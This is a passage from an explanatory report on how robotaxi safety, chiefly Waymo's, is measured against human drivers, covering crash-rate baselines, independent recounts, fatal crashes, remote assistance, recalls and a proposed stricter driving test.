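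The researcher must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody else's car has the same record as each of them. If the researcher compares its one crash per 100 miles with the humans' one crash per 200, the robotaxi appears twice as dangerous. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so counting vehicles gives a human rate 78% higher than counting crashes. Scanlon and colleagues found this mistake in five earlier publications.

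### Correcting for unreported crashes

NHTSA researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. If so, police files contain the other 68%, and dividing the recorded injury-crash rate by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true rate.

Waymo makes this correction in its published injury comparison. In data up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a corrected human baseline of 3.77. Since 0.67 is about 18% of 3.77, Waymo claims an 82% reduction. Without the correction, the calculation is:

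3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56

0.67 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 0.26

The reduction is then about 74%. The number of injury crashes avoided over Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles (those with no human driver in the car) changes more, from 841 to about 510.

The share of crashes that go unreported is uncertain. The national estimate rests partly on a telephone survey, and some of the data are more than ten years old. Waymo acknowledges that the share may vary from place to place and is difficult to put a confidence interval on. The interval around the 82% therefore covers chance variation in the crash counts but not uncertainty about the correction for unreported crashes.

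Missing police reports could also bias the comparison in the other direction. San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records and found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists. Waymo does not adjust its human baseline for serious injuries to account for missing reports, so that baseline is probably too low and the comparison biased against its cars.

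*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) suggests a sensible way to handle this. It makes 15 recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, the source of its acronym. Its authors came from Waymo, its then rival Cruise, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, insurers and universities. They favour outcomes that researchers can measure directly. Where bias is likely to remain, they advise testing how much the result depends on the assumptions, for example by giving results with and without an under-reporting correction, or erring towards understating the robotaxi's safety. On that approach, 82% is Waymo's best estimate and 74% is a cautious one, because it is calculated as if people report every injury crash.

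### Adjusting for where the fleet drives

Even within one city, some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose people have 8 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. The city average is 3.2. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving in the centre, people driving the same mix of streets would average 6.2. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 5 would look worse than the city average but would be safer than people driving that mix.

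*Dynamic Benchmarks*, a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, describes how to make this adjustment by weighting each area's human crash rate by the share of the fleet's miles driven there. Waymo uses this method to adjust for location. Human crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates it relies on are annual averages.

Differences between cities are larger still. Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. A fleet with a rate of 4 in both cities would have 40% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 61% more in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, which are 90% and 65% below the human baselines. Most of the gap between those two reductions comes from the difference in human crash rates.

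The overall baseline of 3.77 is an average of five areas, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each. It will fall if Waymo expands faster in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, even if nobody's driving changes. The next table shows how much the choice of baseline alone can change the result. The two national figures are for 2022.

| Human baseline for injury crashes | Rate per million miles | Reduction implied by Waymo's 0.67 |
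|---|---|---|
| Waymo's areas, corrected for unreported crashes | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo's areas, uncorrected | 2.56 | 74% |
| US ordinary streets, corrected | 1.76 | 62% |
| US ordinary streets, uncorrected | 1.21 | 45% |

The national rows are poor comparisons, because much of the country is easier to drive in than central San Francisco. They are still a useful check, since Waymo's rate is lower than the lowest of the four.

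Local baselines are less precise when the outcome is rare. Scanlon and colleagues' 2022 figure for fatal crashes in San Francisco, 39.5 vehicles per billion miles, is based on 34 vehicles. If these are treated as independent events, the 95% confidence interval is about 27 to 55 vehicles per billion miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since produced local figures for the 50 most populous US urban areas (*High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*).

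### Objections to the average driver

Waymo employees developed much of this method, and nearly every adjustment described here raises the human crash rate, which makes the company look better. Each adjustment has a sound justification, but the method still deserves scrutiny. Waymo responds that journals have peer-reviewed the method and that anyone can rework the results from public data. A 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, provides some outside support. It found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This does not conflict with the 82% figure, which is for injury crashes.

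A more basic complaint is that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who drive drunk. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but says nobody has good local figures for how many miles sober and impaired people drive. It gives a similar reason for not using taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Excluding crashes linked to one bad habit would not solve the problem either. In the NIEON study, Scanlon and colleagues cite research that found drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting.

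As a rough illustration, if impaired people drove 5% of the miles and had 30% of the injury crashes (both figures are invented), the rate for everyone else would be about 2.8 (3.77 × 0.70 ÷ 0.95), and Waymo's would still be 76% lower. To match Waymo, a group of careful drivers would need an injury rate less than a fifth of the average. Comparing Waymo only with newer cars makes little difference, at least in insurance data. A study that Waymo cites found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles, and 90% fewer than models from 2018 to 2021.

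A low crash rate still can't establish that Waymo's cars meet the careful and competent standard. Waymo's rate implies about 180 injury crashes up to June 2026, including those that other people caused. To apply the standard, an investigator would have to examine each crash and ask whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided it, or would have been in that position at all.

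## Driving: what the crash record shows

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver, up to October 2023. Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for people driving in the same areas, a reduction of 85%. That rate amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 20. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% interval is wide, running from a 56% reduction to a 97% one.

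By the end of January 2025, Waymo's record covered 56.7 million miles. That was enough for the company's researchers to find a statistically significant reduction in crashes with serious injuries as well, which they reported in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The total reached 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, the most recent figure as of early October.

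About four-fifths of those miles were therefore driven after January 2025. Waymo pools every version of its software in one record. The oldest versions now contribute little to the total, but a fault in the newest could take months to show up in it.

### Rates up to June 2026

The rates and reductions in the table are Waymo's published figures. The crash counts and intervals follow from them, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rate is exact.

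| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

The uncertainty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers comes almost entirely from the small number of Waymo crashes, and the difference in miles driven hardly matters. Waymo tested this by keeping an earlier count of its own airbag crashes fixed and varying the number of human miles. Beyond 100 million human miles, the interval barely narrowed. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) nevertheless treats Waymo's far smaller mileage as a limit on the comparison,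 pointing out that Americans drive about three trillion miles a year.

The serious-injury figure is the most impressive, but it is also the most sensitive to small changes in the count. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report does, and it lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%. The evidence from single cities is even weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two in the same 8.6 million miles, and would have none about 15% of the time.

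### An independent recount

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoided estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They read the written account in each federal report of a self-driving crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had been an ordinary one. They could then compare the crashes that passed this test directly with police files.

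The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two with too little description, which left 736. They accepted a judgement when two of the three agreed and discussed the rest. They classed 159 incidents, including the doubtful cases, as ones a person would have reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

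That makes 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction is 81%.

The IIHS figure of 81% is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the two studies measured different things. The IIHS researchers put the human injury rate at 1.49 per million miles and Waymo's at 0.28, both less than half the figures Waymo uses. In San Francisco the human rates differ about fivefold, with 1.27 in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's. The IIHS team used the whole urban area and didn't correct for unreported crashes, while Waymo makes that correction and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Both methods show a large reduction, which is reassuring given how different they are, but the close match between the two percentages is partly luck.

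In the recount, the result also varied widely by city. For crashes of all severities, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. When the car was empty, 81% of crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when it was occupied. Empty cars therefore improve Waymo's injury figures somewhat.

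Judging written accounts is subjective, and the companies wrote the accounts. The researchers checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal records. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had classed as clearly reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. This suggests the researchers judged consistently and, if anything, counted too many Waymo crashes. Their paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

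### Crash types and fault

The overall reduction hides large differences between types of crash. The next table uses Waymo's figures for injury crashes up to June 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
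| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. The peer-reviewed paper had already found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

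The front-to-rear result also depends much more than the intersection result on the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 169 front-to-rear crashes to about 115, and the reduction would shrink from 48% to about 23%. The intersection reduction would fall only from 96% to about 95%.

Waymo counts every crash regardless of who caused it, so the front-to-rear row includes both crashes where a Waymo hit the car ahead and crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues separated the two for crashes between two vehicles. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice in 50 million miles, 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher.

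Airbag data fit the same pattern. Waymo's rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle is 82% below the human rate, and its rate of crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself is 95% below. In a rear-end crash, the front airbags usually deploy in the car behind.

Kai Williams read Waymo's federal reports on 78 more recent driverless crashes for Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). These were crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Another 12 crashes involved a stopped Waymo and a vehicle coming from another direction, and in 12 more somebody ran into a moving Waymo. In two, nothing touched the Waymo.

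Fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo hitting a vehicle or pedestrian in circumstances where the Waymo might have been at least partly at fault. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. Waymo says the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph, faster than a human could have. But a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph there before braking.

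These reports present Waymo's account of each crash, and a car can contribute to a collision without being legally at fault. On 27 August 2026 in Denver, for example, a driver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, while Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), but the Waymo may still have braked in a way that people don't expect.

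Neither Waymo's figures nor the IIHS recount shows that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. Such crashes should be more common if Waymo's cars often braked without good reason. The comparison cannot rule out some needless braking, because Waymo's cars may spend more of their time on slow streets than human drivers do. Almost half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

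Waymo's rates also leave out crashes in which nothing touches its car. Understanding AI describes one from October 2025. Because of a routing error, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Leaving out such crashes is consistent with police data, which also omit vehicles that made no contact, but it excludes some of the harm a badly placed car can cause.

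Insurance claims come closer to measuring blame, because people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible. They also don't depend on anyone calling the police. The insurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on two studies. In the first, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. By the rule of three, the true rate of injury claims could still have been as high as 0.8 per million miles. The second study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims, as well as the 92% reduction in injury claims mentioned above. Waymo's researchers helped write the first study, so this is a second source of data more than the work of an independent team.

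Automatic emergency braking cannot explain Waymo's 96% reduction at intersections, and it cannot easily explain why Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent car models. Infobae cites critics who say that comparing a new car full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly proves that such braking works. Waymo says these systems roughly halve the number of times a car runs into the one ahead, a type of crash that accounts for about a quarter of the total.

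### Deaths

There is much less evidence about deaths. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure formula to the national death rate, then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. It calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower.

The national rate is not a good match for Waymo, since it counts people killed, and it includes freeways. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer one. Between 2021 and 2024, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 0.022 per million miles. The rule of three then gives:

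3 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 136 million miles

The earlier national estimate for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, 0.018, would require about 167 million miles. Either total is a minimum, because even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would usually have a fatal crash before reaching it.

Waymo did not manage such a run from the start. Its driverless cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by late August 2026, according to Westword, which reports that none was considered the Waymo's fault:

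- In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in standing traffic. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside.
- In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn. A car then ran him over and drove away, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) recounts.
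- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and he then collided with Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* gives two versions. Police said that the Waymo hit him after he fell into its lane. Waymo said that he struck the left rear of its car, which had slowed to about 5 mph.

The first two crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash does not, because it happened after June and in a city outside the five areas. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. At that rate, Waymo would still have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The lower national rate gives an expected number of about five and a probability of about 13%.

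The upper bound leads to the same conclusion, since after two events it is about 6.3/*n*, or 0.023 per million miles, just above the human rate of 0.022. Waymo's mileage therefore suggests that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but falls slightly short of the usual standard of proof. Including the Dallas crash would mean adding the mileage from July, August and the other cities. The total would then have to reach about 350 million miles to meet that standard with three events.

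Waymo's record looks stronger if the count starts just after a death, or if it includes only deaths for which Waymo was to blame. The first method leaves out a failure. It gives roughly 144 million miles without a fatal crash in the five areas between the end of September 2025 and June 2026, more than the 136 million required. The second method gives no deaths and an upper bound of 0.011 per million miles, but the human rate then has to be limited in the same way. If half of the human drivers in fatal crashes were to blame (an assumed figure), the human rate would also be 0.011, the same as Waymo's upper bound.

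The reduction in serious injuries doesn't establish a similar reduction in deaths, which could be much smaller. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so the two fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones. That leaves one non-fatal serious crash, where human drivers would have had about 50. Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, saying it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

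### What outsiders can check

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that overall safety figures can work as publicity that plays down unusual failures. Waymo chooses which outcomes to compare, which human baseline to use and how to present the results. But it has much less control over the crash count, because federal rules require it to report crashes and the road safety regulator can investigate if the reports look inconsistent.

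Waymo (2025) also lets anyone download the data behind its figures, along with earlier versions and notes on changes in method. The files list each crash's federal report number and the outcomes Waymo assigned to it. They also give mileage by city and by small area, with human drivers' crashes and mileage for the same places. An outsider can therefore reclassify a disputed crash or recalculate the result with a different baseline.

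Mileage is harder to verify. No national rule requires companies to report it, so even the IIHS recount relies on Waymo's own figures. But only a very large error would overturn the injury result. Waymo's injury rate would match the human baseline, uncorrected for unreported crashes, only if the company had overstated its mileage almost fourfold or left out about 500 injury crashes.

The written accounts are also difficult to check because details are withheld. The federal account of the Tempe crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the time to the minute, but the day and the street names are hidden. IIHS found that companies had redacted parts of nearly all the accounts and the whole of some. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results show Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers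 "on a limited scale", but warned that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Reading every account by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

Raw crash totals are no substitute for this work. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in federal records over six months, but that total doesn't account for the miles driven. Many of the crashes Waymo reports are also very minor. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

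### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Teoh and colleagues had to limit their comparison to Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage data. They identified 41 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, nearly all in 2023, that a person would probably have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate.

Tesla reported two injury crashes by its robotaxis in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's human baseline for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. To show a lower rate, Tesla would need about 0.9 million driverless miles there without an injury crash. If the two July crashes count, it would need about 1.9 million. Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't judge who hit whom.

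Zoox, which operates in Las Vegas, had five injury crashes over roughly the same period, and May Mobility, which runs small services in several US cities, had two. These totals are too small to compare with Waymo's, and they include cars with a safety driver on board, so they don't measure driverless operation alone. In one of the May Mobility crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel. His hand kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

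Apollo Go, the largest Chinese fleet whose mileage is known, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. That is enough for a test based on injuries, but the Chinese government does not publish crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about crashes. Some large failures still become public. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Nobody outside China can say whether the fleet's injury rate is higher or lower than that of the human drivers around it.

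## Driving: remote help, limited areas and faults that crash rates miss

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the same streets, but crash rates don't measure everything a driver must be able to do. A licensed driver can use any legal road in any town, cope when traffic lights fail and follow a police officer's hand signals, usually without asking for advice. Comparing a robotaxi with that driver also requires knowing how much human help it gets, which trips it can't make and how often it breaks the law without hitting anything.

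### Who decides when a car asks for help

Remote assistance is advice or instructions that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle. In February 2026 Ed Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they use it. His office put their replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the self-driving truck company Aurora. Waymo's letter in the same file describes the process:

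1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it may have to drive around, and sends a request. Staff don't watch the cars continuously.
2. The request goes to an available agent with the right training for it.
3. The agent answers, perhaps by suggesting a path, usually within seconds. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime and often resolves the question before the answer arrives.
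4. The car checks the suggestion against current conditions and can reject it.

Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training. The other five companies say their staff can advise a vehicle but cannot drive it.

Waymo says its remote staff are not there to prevent imminent collisions, and advice that takes seconds would usually come too late. Emergency braking and swerving are therefore mostly due to the software. Remote staff could still lower the crash rate by guiding cars away from trouble earlier.

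The car's ability to reject a remote agent's advice is a limited safeguard. It can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it requests help when it is unsure, and in those cases it may have little basis to recognize a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

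### How much help the cars get

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. Waymo also treats its ratio of staff to cars as confidential. It says requests per mile have fallen and the raw number is not very informative, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. The robotaxi company Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The mix changed, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

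Waymo has published enough to estimate an upper limit on its own staff's involvement. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) puts about 70 agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles driving more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, and:

4,000,000 miles ÷ (70 agents × 168 hours) ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

If the cars average 15 mph (an assumed figure), they drive for about 23 hours for each hour an agent works. Even if the agents never rested, they could attend to only about 4% of the driving time. This supports the view in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* that the software handles the vast majority of situations alone.

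The staffing figure is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help. If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could answer one for every 2.8 miles driven, but they could also be idle most of the day. The published numbers would fit a car that needs advice every three miles as well as one that needs it every 300, which would be a much more capable driver. The fleet has also grown by about half since February.

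Markey's office is also concerned that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence but not a US one. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from the Philippines and 150 from Waymo's US centres. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote *driving* dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice. Agents can also answer promptly but wrongly, as the school bus case shows.

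Waymo commissioned an outside audit of its remote help programme in 2025. Waymo says the auditors examined training and safety practices and confirmed that its agents assist the cars without driving them. Senator Markey has since asked federal officials to investigate the whole industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Where the cars can drive

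An operating domain is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather in which a company allows its system to run. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning they drive themselves only within such a domain. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports 13 operating areas, five of which had freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Freeway service stopped in mid-November, which limited the cars to surface streets and the speeds allowed there. Waymo says its cars keep strictly to posted limits.

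Someone who passes a driving test in Phoenix can drive to Denver the same day, on freeways, through snow and into unfamiliar towns. Waymo opens each new city in stages, testing first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads. Its published crash comparison uses data from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so it contains very little evidence about driving in snow.

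Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a feature in privately owned cars, needs constant human supervision. Its record doesn't show how well it would drive unsupervised, because a person is there to correct its mistakes.

### Are these cars human-AI hybrids?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving from 2017 to 2022, said in a 2025 podcast interview that self-driving companies had in some sense moved the person out of sight rather than removed them. On this view, Waymo's crash rate reflects people and software working together in areas that suit the software.

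Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, which is a good answer to the objection that it operates only in limited areas. But the comparison doesn't match driving conditions. If Waymo suspends service during a flood and people keep driving, their crashes still count towards the human average.

The usual defense of remote help is that human drivers need help too. Aurora compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, and ordinary drivers use navigation apps and call for a tow. The comparison is fair for a road closure that nobody could have known about, but less convincing for the school bus, because a competent driver already knows whether it is legal to pass one.

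The hybrid's crash rate is the right number for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since the hybrid is what will be on its streets. That rate is weaker evidence that an AI system alone can drive as well as a person. How much weaker depends mainly on how often the cars request remote help, which the companies won't disclose.

### Faults that rarely cause a crash

School districts recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A learner who did the same could expect to fail a driving test. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so these violations do not count toward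 the crash rate.

The counts don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses. In the case involving the remote agent, other drivers also failed to stop, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. A fair comparison would need to include how many stopped buses each group encountered.

HeadTopics also reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, holding up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down the service, and its staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. An outage like this also severely tests remote assistance, because many cars may need help from the same small pool of people at once. In San Antonio in April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected that the water on a flooded road might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in.

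Waymo's longest-running problem of 2026 was freeway construction. Its cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks, starting in Phoenix in early April, according to HeadTopics. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, though a recall in this industry is often a software update. It began returning to freeways on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

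The problem came back after 1 October, with eleven cars entering closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of them entered on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating domain to keep cars away from closures.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* attributes the decision to two incidents. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. It says the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*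 (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, so the crash rate and the incidents gave opposite indications of safety.

The next table shows the main recalls and federal investigations. It draws on these reports, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

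| Problem | Action | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | NHTSA investigation, October 2025; recall of over 3,000 cars, December 2025 | NHTSA is reviewing whether the fix worked; the NTSB has a separate investigation |
| Driving into flooded roads | Recall of over 3,000 cars, 2026 | Waymo has removed high-risk roads from its service areas while it works on a fix |
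| Entering closed freeway lanes | Recall of nearly 3,900 cars, June 2026; second recall, November 2026 | Waymo is still working on the second fix; freeway service is suspended |
| Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Recall after a collision, November 2026 | Waymo finished the update on 6 November |
| Hitting a child in Santa Monica | NHTSA and NTSB investigations | No findings reported |

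Waymo's first fixes did not end either the school bus problem or the freeway problem. NHTSA says most of the reported school bus incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replies that it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, which is encouraging, though police can cite only what they see or what someone reports. According to the Los Angeles Times, NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

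### One fault in every car

Rivers reports that the November recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. A software fault can affect thousands of cars, unlike a person's bad habit, which affects only one. An effective fix can also reach every car within days, faster than anyone could retrain all human drivers.

Shared software also limits what the mileage can show about faults that affect many cars at once. Crashes can reasonably be treated as independent when other drivers hit Waymo's cars one at a time. But 271 million miles may include only a few city-wide power cuts, and if one outage strands 63 cars for the same reason, it is closer to one test of the software than to 63.

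### A stricter driving test

A test closer to what a driving licence permits could work as follows:

1. An independent tester picks ten cities at random from those where the company has never mapped or tested, and names them on the first day. The company may use any map or traffic service that an ordinary driver can buy.
2. The tester samples trips that local people actually make, on any legal road, including freeways. Refusing a trip counts as a failure, and so does a long detour to avoid a difficult road.
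3. The test runs for a year in whatever weather comes, except when the authorities tell everyone to stay off the roads.
4. Nobody advises the car on how to drive. The passenger may state a destination, and the company may send a tow truck, but a car that needs rescuing for anything other than a mechanical breakdown has failed the trip.

Cutting off remote staff in live traffic could be dangerous. They can stay connected during the test if the car records, before any advice arrives, what it would do without it. A reviewer then fails every trip on which the advice changed the car's behaviour or the car waited for an answer.

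The tester scores crashes, rule-breaking and unfinished trips separately, and the table gives an example of each. The human crash rate is the national rate for ordinary streets, corrected for unreported crashes. The other two human rates are invented.

| Failure | Human rate | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 1.76 per million miles | About 15 million miles, if the car's true rate is half the human one |
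| Illegally passing a stopped school bus | 1 in 100 buses | About 300 buses with no violation |
| Trip not finished unaided | 1 in 1,000 trips | About 3,000 trips with no failure |

At the mileage Waymo reported in February, about 220 cars, or 22 in each city, could cover 15 million miles in a year. Including freeways would require more miles, because people crash less often there. The same cars would complete 3,000 trips in about a day. Those trips could therefore reveal a serious weakness in basic competence long before there were enough crashes to draw conclusions from, although the trips must still cover every season.

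Human rates of rule-breaking are the hardest to measure. Volunteers with cameras in their cars would probably drive better than usual, so roadside cameras that record both human drivers and driverless cars would be fairer. Police notices could supplement the camera data. California has let officers issue "notices of noncompliance" to driverless car companies since 1 July 2026, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The tester would need the number of notices per mile and a similar figure for human drivers on the same roads.

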